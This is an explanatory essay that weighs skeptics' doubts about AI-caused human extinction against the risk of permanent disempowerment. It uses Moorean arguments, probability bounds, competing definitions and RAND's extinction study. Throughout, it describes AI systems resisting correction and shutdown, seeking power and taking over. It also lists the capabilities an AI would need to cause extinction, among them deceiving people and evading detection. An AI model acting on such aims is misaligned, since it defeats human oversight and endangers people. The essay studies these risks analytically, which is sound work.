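# Human extinction or permanent disempowerment: what skeptics of AI risk find implausible

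## How an implausible conclusion can count against an argument

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems cause human extinction or otherwise destroy humanity's long-term potential. People who take this risk seriously usually argue for it step by step, from premises about how capable AI will become and how hard it will be to control. Skeptics commonly reply that the conclusion, the death of everyone on Earth, is absurd, so one of the premises must be false, even if they can't say which one. Philosophers know this kind of reply from an older debate about whether anyone can know that the physical world exists, and some have tried to work out when it is reasonable.

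### The argument for AI catastrophe

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) lays out the usual argument for existential risk from AI in five steps. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want from a machine, as King Midas did when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. Almost any aim gives a system reason to gather resources and to keep itself running, since it can't achieve the aim if someone switches it off. A system able to improve its own design could soon far exceed human intelligence. When people notice that its aims are wrong and try to correct them, it resists. By then it can outplan them, so they do not regain control.

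The reasoning stops there, at the loss of control. Swoboda and colleagues propose to read "existential risk" mainly as the risk of extinction, yet none of the five steps contains a reason why the machines would go on to kill everyone. To reach that conclusion the argument needs a further premise. In plain terms:

1. People will build AI systems that far surpass humans at planning, research and persuasion.
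2. At least some of these systems will be misaligned, meaning that their aims conflict with what their developers or users intended.
3. Misaligned systems will try to take power, because power helps with nearly any aim.
4. They will succeed, and humans will never regain control.
5. Once in control, they will bring about the death of every human being.

Therefore AI will cause human extinction.

Someone can accept the argument that AI systems will take control and still doubt that they would kill everyone. That person expects permanent disempowerment, in which humans lose the ability to decide their collective future and never get it back, whether or not they survive.

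### Moore's hands

The reply from absurdity is named after the British philosopher G. E. Moore. A skeptic about the external world argues that nobody can rule out being in a dream, or being deceived by a demon who produces all their experiences, so nobody knows that physical objects exist. Moore (1962) answered this argument in *Proof of an External World*, a lecture he first gave in 1939, by holding up his hands. Here is one hand, he said, and here is another, so at least two external objects exist. He thought this met his three requirements for a proof, which were that the premise differ from the conclusion, that he know the premise to be true, and that the conclusion follow from it. He admitted that he could not prove that he had hands, but he saw no difficulty in this, because "I can know things, which I cannot prove."

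Moore's essay *Four Forms of Scepticism* makes the comparison clearer. Bertrand Russell had held that nobody knows for certain that the thing in front of them is a pencil. Moore counted four assumptions behind this view: that he does not know about the pencil immediately, that its existence does not follow from anything he does know immediately, that his belief must then rest on analogy or induction, and that nothing resting on analogy or induction is certain. He was surer that he knew it was a pencil than he was of any of the four. He accepted the first three and doubted the last, but his comparison did not depend on which one was wrong.

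Philosophers call this a Moorean shift, which means rejecting a premise of an argument because denying it is more believable than accepting the conclusion. Someone who argues that AI will cause a catastrophe and someone who makes this shift agree on the first line below but disagree on the second.

| The argument | The Moorean shift |
|---|---|
| If all the premises are true, AI will kill everyone. | If all the premises are true, AI will kill everyone. |
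| All the premises are true. | AI will not kill everyone. |
| So AI will kill everyone. | So at least one premise is false. |

Both forms are valid. A Moorean shift does not identify which premise is false, whereas an ordinary rebuttal does. Svarc, for example, replies to a philosophical paper on AI destroying humanity by arguing that the paper fails to establish that extremely powerful AI systems will come into destructive conflict with people.

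Philosophers still disagree about whether the move works even against Moore's own target, skepticism about the external world. In *So Was Moore Basically Right* (2026), Crispin Wright disputes Leite's view that ordinary thinking, before any philosophy, already contains enough to rebut that skepticism. A long-standing complaint is that Moore's proof is circular, because seeing a hand supports "here is a hand" only for someone who already accepts that there is an external world. Someone who argues for AI risk can likewise complain that the listener rejects the argument by assuming that humanity will survive. The complaint is fair if the listener has no other reason to expect survival.

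### From certainty to probability

Moore compared certainties, but doubts about AI come in degrees. Suppose that a set of premises entails a conclusion C. Then C is true in every possible situation where all the premises are true, and perhaps in some others too. So the premises together can be no more probable than C:

P(all the premises are true) ≤ P(C)

The conclusion can be more probable than the premises because it might come true in a way they don't cover. For instance, AI could help a group of people make a lethal pathogen without taking power itself.

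A skeptic who gives AI-caused extinction a probability of 1 percent can give the five premises together at most 1 percent. The probability that all five are true is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. If she spreads her doubt evenly, each of these probabilities is just under 40 percent, because 0.4 multiplied by itself five times is about 0.01. If she instead sets four of them at 90 percent, the remaining one can be at most about 1.5 percent.

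Another listener is 90 percent confident of each of the five premises, given the ones before it. The probability he gives to all five being true should then be 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, and he must give extinction at least that probability. If he gives it 1 percent instead, his beliefs are inconsistent and he must change some of them.

The same relation can be stated in terms of uncertainty, which is one minus probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives the theorem that in a valid argument, the uncertainty of the conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. So if a conclusion is 99 percent uncertain, the uncertainties of its premises must add up to at least 99 percent. With five premises, that averages at least about 20 percent each, so at least one premise must have a probability of about 80 percent or less.

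This is a weaker requirement than the 40 percent above, because the theorem also covers cases in which no two premises are false together. For example, in a lottery with a thousand tickets and one winner, "this ticket will lose" is 99.9 percent probable for each ticket, but "every ticket will lose" is certainly false. So a person can consistently find each premise of an argument fairly plausible and still reject the conclusion. With only five premises, though, they must have substantial doubt about at least one of them.

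### Where the improbability comes from

This arithmetic doesn't settle whether to revise the premises or the conclusion. Someone who gives the conclusion 1 percent and the premises 90 percent could become less confident in the premises or more confident in the conclusion. Moore saw this difficulty and asked how on earth anyone was to decide which of two things it is rational to be most certain of.

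McPherson (2009), in *Moorean Arguments and Moral Revisionism*, outlines how confidence that a conclusion is false can count against an argument for it. Strong confidence is not enough by itself, since a rule of following one's confidence would also allow wishful thinking and denial. But confidence is still indirect evidence, because people are often surer of things for which they have better evidence. McPherson gives the example of two friends who split a restaurant bill and get different totals. If both know that one of them is much better at arithmetic, they can reasonably accept that person's total without finding the other's mistake.

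McPherson lists five such indirect signs for Moorean arguments: how confident people are on each side, how widely ordinary people share the belief, how much else they would have to give up if it were false, how well each side fits with trusted methods of inquiry, and whether there is a credible explanation of why people would hold the belief even if it were wrong. "I have hands" does well on nearly all of these, while "This brick is solid, so atomic physics is mistaken" does badly. People may once have been confident and widely agreed that the brick was solid, but giving up that belief changes little else, experiments support atomic physics, and it is easy to see why people assumed that a brick with no visible holes contains no empty space.

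The belief that AI will not kill everyone falls somewhere between the examples of the hands and the brick. Many people are very confident of it, but there is no expert consensus. Swoboda and colleagues point out that the leading AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun differ so much about the danger that at least one camp must be fundamentally wrong. Accepting the AI argument's conclusion would upset a person's plans and hopes but not their beliefs about physics or history, so it would be a far smaller revision than giving up belief in the external world. But the argument is a forecast, and it has nothing like the experimental support for atomic theory. The skeptic's disbelief therefore deserves some weight, though much less than Moore's belief in his hands.

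How much weight depends on what lies behind the feeling. The forum post *Formalizing the “AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous” argument* (x-risk is short for existential risk) is an attempt to find out. Its writer suggests several grounds that a person might have without spelling them out:

- The total value of what humans consume has tended to rise for some 12,000 years, through all sorts of disasters, and extinction would end that trend.
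- Clever theories often fail in ways their supporters did not foresee.
- Those who warn of doom may gain status or donations if others believe them.
- Weak ideas tend to reach the public only if they make good stories, so a resemblance to science fiction counts somewhat against an idea one has heard.

These considerations carry some weight, but commenters on the post pointed out their limits. The growth curve breaks down as a model in 2047, after which it yields imaginary numbers. A past without extinction is also weaker evidence than it looks, because no civilization can find its own extinction in its history. Several commenters thought such rules of thumb were useful for deciding whether to look into a subject, but a poor substitute for looking into it. The post's writer thought that one well-known pessimistic model of AI progress implied a risk of about 99 percent, and lowered this to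 about 60 percent to allow for the ways theories go wrong. That is a large reduction, but the result is still far above 1 percent.

Finding a conclusion improbable limits how confident a person can be in the premises, but that limit is only as good as their independent reasons for doubting the conclusion. A feeling of absurdity may be a sign that they have such reasons, but it is not itself a reason. Someone who cannot name any should expect the premises to make the conclusion seem at least a little more likely.

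### What the skeptics disbelieve

Published skeptics often doubt specifically that AI would kill everyone. Swoboda and colleagues collect several examples from interviews and opinion pieces. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told *El País* in 2024 that AI systems getting out of control and destroying humanity was "very unlikely and speculative". She did not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, such as that "killing all humans is not right". In 2016 an interviewer put the extinction scenario to Eric Schmidt, then at Google's parent company Alphabet, and he replied, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" He thought people would then turn the computers off. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, mainly because of malicious use.

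Some of these skeptics' reasons for doubting extinction also apply to permanent disempowerment. If Mitchell is right that a superintelligence would share human values, it would presumably not seize power either. It is less clear whether Schmidt's reply applies. People who can switch the machines off have not lost control, so in that sense he denies the takeover as well. But a slow loss of influence might attract much less attention than a campaign of killing, which is about the most noticeable thing an AI system could do.

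Blake Richards and three co-authors come closer to the last step in a 2023 article in the magazine *Noema*. They argued that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy and computer chips and would therefore want to preserve humanity. That dependence would give it a reason to keep people alive, but not to let them govern themselves. Richards and his co-authors also doubted the takeover, because they thought it would require a fully automated economy, with many chances to stop along the way.

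Other skeptics specify which claim they reject. In *Against Doom & Pause AI*, Gyges rejects the claim that sufficiently advanced AI will almost certainly kill everyone, and regards AI as roughly a normal science, dangerous in the way physics and biology are, but perhaps more so. This position is milder than finding extinction absurd, since someone who put the risk at 20 percent could hold it too. On the essay's LessWrong version, one commenter disputes only a high probability of "near extinction" and sets aside whether less bad outcomes, which the commenter calls dystopias, are probable.

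Remarks in interviews are weak evidence of what someone would say about an outcome the interviewer never mentioned. A skeptic who calls the AI argument absurd may doubt only that everyone would die, or may already doubt the loss of control that would come first. If a proponent responds by giving up extinction and defending only permanent disempowerment, does that answer the skeptic or change the claim under dispute?

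## What extinction, disempowerment and existential catastrophe mean

A proponent who drops the extinction claim and defends only the claim of permanent disempowerment has to explain how the two outcomes differ. Published definitions vary. One forecasting tournament counted humanity as extinct in a world with 4,000 survivors, and some writers on disempowerment exclude cases in which humanity gives up power deliberately.

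### Extinction

In its plainest sense, human extinction means that nobody is left. A scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, uses the word this way in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a Scientific American article on whether an AI could go rogue and kill every human. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define extinction biologically, as no living member of *Homo sapiens* remaining, in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* A disaster that kills billions, or leaves the survivors unable to have children, is not extinction while anyone is still alive.

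Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* defines extinction as every human dying within 300 years of a takeover by misaligned AI systems, and because of that takeover. It counts someone as dead if an AI rewires their brain without consent and turns them into a very different person, but not if they freely agree to an upload, in which a computer scans the brain and runs it as software. It also doesn't count as extinction a case where people make an informed decision to stop existing when they could have carried on. So if all of humanity freely chose to upload, Sienicki and Sienicki would have to call the species extinct, but Redwood Research would not.

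Forecasters need a threshold that somebody could check. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which domain experts and superforecasters (generalists with a record of accuracy on short-range questions) estimated risks to humanity. For AI-caused extinction, the organizers set the threshold at a world population below 5,000, so it would count as extinction even if 3,000 people survived on remote islands. A separate question covered catastrophe, meaning the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. In a survey after the tournament, the organizers asked about "human extinction" without giving a threshold, so respondents in the two exercises were answering slightly different questions.

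Any event that kills everyone also brings the population below 5,000, so a forecaster should give the tournament's version of extinction at least as high a probability as literal extinction for the same cause and date. The difference between the two probabilities is the chance that a disaster would leave some people alive, but fewer than 5,000.

In a 2023 follow-up project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues used yet another outcome. They asked for the probability of an "existential catastrophe", which they defined as either extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. A collapse is unrecoverable if, starting before 2100, the human population stays below one million or world output stays below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) for at least a million years. The world produced roughly $100 trillion in 2022, so output would have to fall by about 99 percent and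 stay there for more than three times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed.

Each project's threshold covers outcomes that the other's does not. If the population fell to 4,000 and recovered over the next 20,000 years, that would count as extinction in the tournament but not as an existential catastrophe in the follow-up. If half a million people lived on for a million years, that would count as an existential catastrophe in the follow-up but not as extinction in the tournament. The researchers had wanted to stay closer to the philosopher Toby Ord's broader definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, but they found no satisfactory test for whether that had happened. A rich, populous world under permanent AI control meets neither threshold, so someone who gave their question a very low probability has not said that permanent disempowerment is improbable.

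### Disempowerment

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) examines the risk of AI systems seeking power in ways nobody intended and "permanently disempowering" nearly all of humanity. A single system might do this, or many competing systems might. Carlsmith compares the position of humans in this scenario to that of chimpanzees today, who have no say in how the world is run even though no single person or institution runs it. He also considers an intermediate outcome, in which misaligned systems hold some power that humans cannot take back, while humans keep the rest. Carlsmith thinks this would be dire and perhaps unstable, because such systems would probably have reason to keep increasing their share.

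This leaves open what kind of power people would lose. Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* separates three kinds of loss. Domination means that AI systems have illegitimate power to make people do things they would not otherwise do. A basketball coach also has power over the players, but it is legitimate because they consent to it and it is used for their good. Incapacitation means that people can no longer build good lives for themselves, for instance because they cannot get food and shelter or form relationships. Disenfranchisement means that humans lack influence over the decisions that shape civilization.

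People can suffer one of these losses without the others. AI systems might employ people on generous terms and leave them free to live well, while humans had no influence on where society was heading. An AI system that ran a company and bullied its staff would dominate them, but humanity would still decide its own future. Only disenfranchisement comes close to what people usually fear from an AI takeover, and Bales treats even that as a matter of degree.

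Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, notes that a critic can separate these senses and question whether the most troubling ones will come about. The usual argument for AI catastrophe requires systems that would pursue power to the point of permanently and catastrophically disempowering humanity. Thorstad points out that many people want money, but very few want total control of the human race. Evidence that AI systems will acquire wealth or gain some hold over particular people is therefore not yet evidence that AI will permanently disempower humanity, which is still a very strong claim, even if it may be weaker than the claim that AI will cause extinction.

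Much of the claim's strength comes from the word "permanent". None of Bales's three kinds of loss has to be permanent. He describes a case in which an AI system oppresses people only while it needs their labor or their resistance threatens it, and leaves them alone once it is capable enough that neither matters. For Sienicki and Sienicki, disempowerment is permanent when people have lost both meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course and every realistic means of regaining it. Neither dependence on AI nor a long interruption of human control is enough. They similarly argue that a society's failure to recover from civilizational collapse by a certain date does not prove that it never will.

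Nobody can observe permanence directly, so anyone who argues that disempowerment would be permanent has to explain why people would never regain their influence. For example, AI systems might control the weapons and factories and be able to stop any attempt. The case for extinction doesn't need this step, because no one would be left to regain influence, but permanent disempowerment covers more possible futures than extinction does.

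Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants by what year, if ever, they expected to agree that AI had "displaced humans as the primary force that determines what happens in the future". To count, AI would have to dominate people at least as thoroughly as people dominated other species in 2023. This resembles Carlsmith's chimpanzee comparison, but the wording does not require that the change be permanent or that anyone object to it. A society that chose to defer to AI advisers might qualify. Rosenberg and colleagues note that not every participant would see the outcome as negative. The answers are much better evidence of when participants expect AI to become dominant than of how likely they think it is that humans will lose control against their will and never regain it.

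Humans could also be permanently disempowered without an AI takeover. Redwood Research defines takeover narrowly, as the seizure of effectively all power by AI systems that go egregiously against their developers' intentions and that no other group of humans controls. Power that AI systems gain by trading with people does not count if they largely keep their side of the deals. Jan Kulveit and five co-authors argue that humans could lose their influence gradually, without any coordinated power-seeking by AI. According to the summary quoted in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the main cause is that machines become more competitive than people in almost every role in society, including work and decision-making.

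### Existential catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a standard definition of existential risk in 2013. According to the review *Extinction of the human species*, it is a risk that intelligent life from Earth will die out too early or permanently lose most of its "potential for desirable future development". Ord defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which is similar in scope. Both definitions can cover extinction, permanent disempowerment, and a collapse from which civilization never recovers.

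Unlike extinction and disempowerment, existential catastrophe involves a value judgment. We can tell whether people are alive or control their future without deciding what would be good, but we need some view of what is desirable to say that they have lost their potential for *desirable* development. Carlsmith therefore makes it a separate premise that the disempowerment of humanity would be an existential catastrophe. Someone who expected AI systems to build a splendid civilization could accept that humans will lose all power but reject this last premise.

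Even the extinction of *Homo sapiens* meets these definitions only with a further assumption. AI systems that people build on Earth might count as Earth-originating intelligent life. If they killed everyone and then flourished, intelligent life would not have gone extinct, so any catastrophe would have to consist of the lost potential. Ord says that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to. Sienicki and Sienicki address the problem by explicitly assuming that the end of the human species would also end the prospects that matter for humanity's future.

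It is also hard to say what "potential" is. In a long footnote, Carlsmith works through two readings and finds trouble with both:

- Potential might be the value of the best future still open to us. But if AI rulers could choose to create a wonderful world, that future remains open in a sense, however unlikely they are to choose it. Carlsmith compares his own ability to jump out of a window, which is open to him although he won't do it. On this reading a takeover might destroy no potential at all.
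- Potential might instead be the expected value of the future, which takes account of how likely each outcome is. But then bad news could be an existential catastrophe. If astronomers found that the universe was much smaller than they had thought, the expected value of the future would drop, although nothing had happened to anyone.

Carlsmith does not resolve this. He defines existential catastrophe more loosely, as an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths along which civilization could *realistically* develop. That covers the AI rulers well enough, since a future they would almost certainly never choose is hardly realistic. But two people could easily use the same words and estimate different things. The risk of confusion is greater still with the 2023 follow-up, where "existential catastrophe" refers to a population or output figure, regardless of who is in charge.

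### Five test cases

The table illustrates the differences with five imagined futures and assumes that each arrangement lasts forever. The last column uses the broad sense of permanent disempowerment, which can apply even if no one survives.

| Future | Every human dead? | Existential catastrophe for Rosenberg and colleagues? | Takeover for Redwood Research? | Permanent disempowerment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
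| AI systems seize power; 3,000 people survive in isolated villages | No | Yes, if the population stays below a million | Yes | Yes |
| AI systems seize power; billions live comfortably with no say | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A pandemic made with AI kills everyone; no AI holds power | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if the cause does not matter |
| Humans willingly hand over control | No | No | No | Yes, unless consent rules it out |
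| A few humans rule through AI | No | No | No | Not for humanity as a whole |

The villagers would count as extinct under the tournament's threshold of 5,000, but a group of 6,000 with no more power would not. They might run their own villages well. In Bales's terms, nobody has incapacitated them, and perhaps nobody actively dominates them, but they have no influence over what becomes of civilization. A skeptic who finds extinction absurd because somebody would always survive in a remote place has given no reason to doubt this outcome.

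A future in which people are comfortable but have no say can be more or less benign. Nautilus' *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* describes how machines with a flawed copy of human values might produce a failed utopia, and gives as one example Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect people from harm so strictly that they forbid almost everything worth doing. The people are safe, but they have lost both their influence and the capacity to build meaningful lives. In a gentler version, people could do anything they liked except change who was in charge. Whether this would still be domination depends on the theory of power. Bales mentions one view on which power over others is domination unless the holder uses it for their benefit, and another on which it is not domination as long as they in fact benefit. Surveys about welfare would miss the gentler version.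 Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a fall in average human well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale, among other bad outcomes, and a contented population with no power would score well above that.

The pandemic literally disempowers people by killing them, because nobody is left to decide anything. But no AI system has gained power over anyone in this case, so Carlsmith's argument, which concerns systems that seek power, does not apply. If a proponent counts the pandemic as disempowerment, the word no longer describes a loss of control to AI, which is what most people will take it to mean.

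There is more disagreement about consent. Carlsmith restricts his concern to *unintentional* disempowerment. He allows that sharing power with AI agents may be the right path for humanity, as long as people choose it deliberately and knowingly. The "primary force" question has no such restriction, and Bales mostly sets aside whether a given form of disempowerment is undesirable. Real transfers of power may be neither clearly intentional nor clearly unintentional. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people and institutions might delegate one decision after another to AI, each time for sensible reasons, and so weaken the institutions through which they could have changed course. Nobody would have chosen that result, even though each step was voluntary. It seems wrong to call this an informed choice to give up control, so gradual disempowerment should count as disempowerment even where no one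 resisted it.

If a small group rules through AI, nearly everyone else loses power. Bales mentions this as one form of disempowerment but does not classify it as disenfranchisement, because humanity still shapes civilization, even if only through a single dictator. Redwood Research likewise excludes AI systems that a human group controls. Such a dictatorship could still be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's or Ord's sense if it lasted and closed off most good futures. It is better to treat it as a separate danger, since a skeptic could think it quite likely and still deny that AI systems would ever escape human control.

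### How disempowerment includes extinction

Suppose that AI systems take over and then kill everyone. Humans had already lost control, and now they can't regain it, so every future of this kind is also a case of permanent disempowerment. There may be others in which humans lose control and survive. Therefore:

P(takeover followed by extinction) ≤ P(permanent disempowerment)

This is true whatever anyone thinks about AI, for the same reason that a randomly chosen person is at least as likely to be a musician as a left-handed musician.

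Extinction without a takeover, such as by accident or misuse, counts as permanent disempowerment if the term covers any condition in which humanity can never again determine its future. On that definition all extinction is disempowerment, so P(extinction) ≤ P(permanent disempowerment) without qualification. Bales writes only that extinction would "plausibly" bring disenfranchisement, because people might leave behind a plan that AI systems carried out after everyone had died, and humans would then in a sense still be directing civilization. This exception is too unlikely to change anyone's estimates much.

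On a narrower definition, which includes only disempowerment through an AI takeover, the inequality can fail. Both totals contain the futures in which a takeover leads to extinction, so the comparison depends on what each contains besides. Disempowerment through takeover is at least as probable as extinction if, and only if,

P(takeover with survivors) ≥ P(extinction without a takeover)

Someone might give a 0.6 percent chance to an AI takeover followed by extinction, and 0.4 percent to AI-caused extinction without a takeover, for example through a pathogen that terrorists design with AI's help. Their total for extinction is then 1 percent. If they also give 3 percent to a takeover that leaves survivors, their total for takeover is 3.6 percent, well above extinction. If they give that outcome only 0.1 percent, their total for takeover is 0.7 percent, and extinction is likelier. It is consistent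 to think extinction likelier than takeover, and Eric Schmidt, who has called AI an existential risk mainly because of malicious use, might well think so.

Proponents who say that disempowerment is easier to believe than extinction should therefore either use the broad definition or compare takeover only with the extinction that would follow from it. They should also use the same end date for both. If AI systems took over in 2095 and the last human died in 2150, the takeover would fall within a forecast for 2100 but the extinction would not. Someone could consistently think extinction by 2200 more likely than disempowerment by 2100.

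Even if permanent disempowerment is defined to include extinction and both estimates cover the same period, the probability of extinction sets only a minimum for the probability of disempowerment. A skeptic who gives extinction a 1 percent chance must give permanent disempowerment at least 1 percent, but could consistently give it any higher figure.

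## Why killing every human would be hard

A skeptic can have a good reason for thinking extinction much less likely than permanent disempowerment. To take control of the world, AI systems would have to overcome the people and institutions able to stop them. To cause extinction, they would also have to bring about the deaths of people who could never have stopped them, such as herders in the Sahara and families on remote islands. The resilience argument runs roughly as follows:

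1. Humans are numerous, live almost everywhere and adapt quickly, so nearly any disaster would leave some of them alive.
2. A few thousand survivors could eventually restore the species.
3. The last survivors would cost the most to find and kill, and they would threaten an AI system the least.
4. So AI would cause extinction only through a deliberate and sustained effort to kill everyone.

To conclude that extinction is improbable because killing every human would be hard, skeptics must also argue that AI systems are unlikely to make the effort, or would probably fail if they did. The argument also applies only to the last step of the case for AI catastrophe, from control of the world to the death of everyone, and gives little reason to doubt that AI systems could take control.

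### How many people would survive a disaster

The world has about 8.2 billion people, so a pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of them would leave more than 800,000 alive, as the RAND scientist Michael Vermeer notes in Scientific American. A disaster that killed 99.9999 percent would leave about 8,200, and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors. The death rate would have to reach 99.99999999 percent before the expected number of survivors fell below one.

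These figures assume that the disaster reaches everyone. If a disease killed 99.99 percent of the people it infected but never reached 1 percent of the population, those 82 million people would survive too.

Past disasters have killed a far smaller share of the world's population than extinction would require. The review *Extinction of the human species* puts the toll of the 1918 influenza at 1 to 5 percent of the world's population. The closest precedent is probably the epidemics that European colonists carried to the Americas, which killed an estimated 90 percent of the indigenous people there but still left millions of descendants. One team of modelers estimates that a nuclear war between Russia and the United States could kill more than 5 billion people, while another team expects less soot and a milder outcome. The review concludes that nuclear war would probably not cause extinction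 directly, but would leave humanity much less able to deal with other threats.

A disaster could also kill most people and leave the rest unable to feed themselves. Luisa Rodriguez, who has studied whether the collapse of civilization would lead fairly directly to extinction, discusses one such scenario in 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (2021), an interview by Robert Wiblin and Keiran Harris. In it, a nuclear winter makes farming almost impossible for ten years, and the last survivors starve or freeze. She considers this kind of extinction unlikely because catastrophes tend to hit some regions much harder than others.

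Having many separate groups of survivors can make extinction much less likely. Suppose that 800,000 survivors live in 80 groups, each with a 90 percent chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.9⁸⁰, or about 1 in 4,600. This result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. A bad harvest in one valley does not cause a bad harvest on another continent, but a darkened sky could ruin both.

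### How few people could restore the species

In conservation biology, a species' minimum viable population is the smallest population that has a given probability of surviving for a given period, so the number depends on the probability and period chosen.

A common rule of thumb, the 50/500 rule, sets the minimum effective population at 50 in the short term, to avoid harmful inbreeding, and at 500 in the long term. Effective size measures how well a population preserves its genetic variety, and it is usually far below the headcount because some individuals leave many offspring and others leave none. *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes* converts the long-term figure into an actual population of 2,500 to 5,000. It also cites an analysis of 102 vertebrate populations in which the median requirement was 5,816 adults.

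Most estimates of the smallest human population that could survive come from people who plan space settlements. *World ships* (2020), a feasibility study of ships that would carry whole communities to other stars, lists seven estimates. In *Computing the minimal crew for a multi-generational space travel towards Proxima Centauri* (2018), Marin and Beluffi simulated such a voyage and found that 98 people could be enough. *Challenges for the human immune system after leaving Earth* describes a simulation in which 22 people were enough to sustain a Mars settlement. The estimates vary widely, largely because they answer different questions.

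| Estimate | Minimum number | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Mars settlement, described in *Challenges for the human immune system after leaving Earth* | 22 | The colony must keep at least 10 members for 28 years |
| Marin and Beluffi | 98 | Voyagers choose partners so as to limit inbreeding |
| An earlier voyage simulation | 150–180 | Voyagers have children only within a narrow range of ages |
| Rodriguez, according to Wiblin and Harris | 300 | Survivors of a catastrophe rebuild the population |
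| Long-term rule for wildlife | 2,500–5,000 | Nobody manages who breeds with whom |
| A voyage estimate by Smith | 14,000–44,000 | Calculated from statistics, without repeated simulation |

The lowest figures are weak evidence about survivors on Earth. Twenty-eight years is about one generation, and Marin and Beluffi describe their 98 as a lower limit that could rise once the model includes more population genetics. Starship planners can also pick healthy, unrelated founders from all of humanity, whereas the survivors of a catastrophe would be whoever happened to live through it, and they might not be able to reach one another. If 3,000 people survived in ten villages that never met, each village would be a separate population of 300.

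To stay alive, a small group needs labor and engineering skills as well as genetic diversity. *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* notes that earlier estimates covered genetic diversity and social adaptation but left out labor and skills. These matter less on Earth, where survivors would not have to make their own air, but they would still have to produce food in a damaged environment with whatever skills they had.

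Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could revive the species, which seems a reasonable middle estimate. The 800,000 survivors in his example far exceed even the highest figure in the table, so they should be enough unless they live in groups too small and isolated to last. A smaller population would have a higher risk of dying out, perhaps over many generations, but could still survive.

### Why an AI might leave the last survivors alone

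In the 2022 tournament, one team of forecasters reported that the most common argument against AI-caused extinction was the difficulty of killing all but 5,000 people. The team wrote that even a misaligned superintelligence that was already killing people would have to be explicitly focused on extinction, because tracking down enough people would take enormous resources.

Another team gave examples of who would be left. About two million people live in the Sahara, one of the most hostile places on Earth. Uncontacted peoples number about ten thousand and do not rely on the rest of civilization for anything. A third team thought that a single uncontacted tribe, if it isolated itself completely, would be enough for humanity to survive the worst possible bioweapon. Such a tribe would prevent literal extinction, but if it were the only survivor and had a few hundred people, humanity would still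 have counted as extinct under the tournament's threshold, and the tribe's long-term prospects would be uncertain.

The forecasters also doubted that an AI would have any motive to kill the last survivors. One team thought that even a "paperclip maximizer", an imagined AI that turns everything it can into paper clips, would be unlikely to search every small island and jungle village for people to use as raw material. The team also thought that an AI that feared being switched off would not see such people as a threat. Another team did not expect an AI to exterminate people living tribal lives in remote places, just as it would not expect an AI to exterminate every raccoon in the world, because both pose little or no threat to the AI.

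These are good reasons to doubt that an AI would hunt down the last survivors, but weaker reasons to think that those people would be safe. An AI could also kill them as a side effect of industrial growth that made the planet unlivable for humans.

Some of the tournament's rationales would also count against an AI takeover. One team expected the world's armed forces to fight back while an AI was still trying to secure its supplies of chips, minerals and robots. The United States has forces all over the world and under the sea, and the team thought Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan might join in. If that defense succeeded, humans would survive and keep control, so a skeptic who relies on it should lower the probability of disempowerment as well as extinction. But the uncontacted tribes are no reason to think disempowerment unlikely, because nobody expects them to defeat a superintelligence.

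Forecasters with higher estimates replied that advanced AI might develop technologies that nobody has yet thought of. This is a fair reason not to treat the difficulty as fixed, but it doesn't identify a mechanism or show how likely such a technology is or when it might arrive.

### RAND's search for a way it could happen

In May 2025 RAND published a more systematic study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. They tried to disprove the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed. Vermeer explains in *Scientific American* that they asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

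They examined three threats and reached a different verdict on each. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the main conclusions:

- **Nuclear war:** They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction. The nine nuclear powers have more than 12,000 warheads, but Vermeer writes that even if an AI launched all of them, some people would probably survive and might rebuild the population.
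- **Pathogens:** They could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, and they could not rule it out. The main obstacle for an AI would be reaching communities that had isolated themselves.
- **Climate:** Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction even if AI accelerated it, because people could move to places that remained habitable. Malicious geoengineering, meaning a deliberate effort to overheat the planet, was a true extinction threat. It was unclear, however, what part AI would play in bringing it about.

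The geoengineering result came closest to refuting their hypothesis, and they called it a potential falsification. Being spread out also helps people least in this case, because those on a remote island may escape a war or an epidemic but not a change in the whole planet's climate.

In all three cases, they concluded, extinction would be plausible only if someone intended it, and even then that actor would face great obstacles. An AI would need four things:

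- the objective of causing human extinction;
- control over, or access to, key physical systems;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, and to avoid detection for long enough;
- the ability to keep operating without humans to maintain it.

The need to operate without humans is a serious obstacle at present. If an AI killed most of the people who run power stations and data centers, it would probably stop running before it killed the rest. Vermeer writes that an AI lacking any of the four would fail. But he thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally, and concludes that it is "not absurd" to say AI could one day kill us all.

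That is a significant concession from a team that had expected the opposite. It counts against the view that extinction is too ridiculous to consider, but not against the view that it is very unlikely. RAND gave no probability, and Vermeer writes that his team doubted such estimates would be useful to policymakers.

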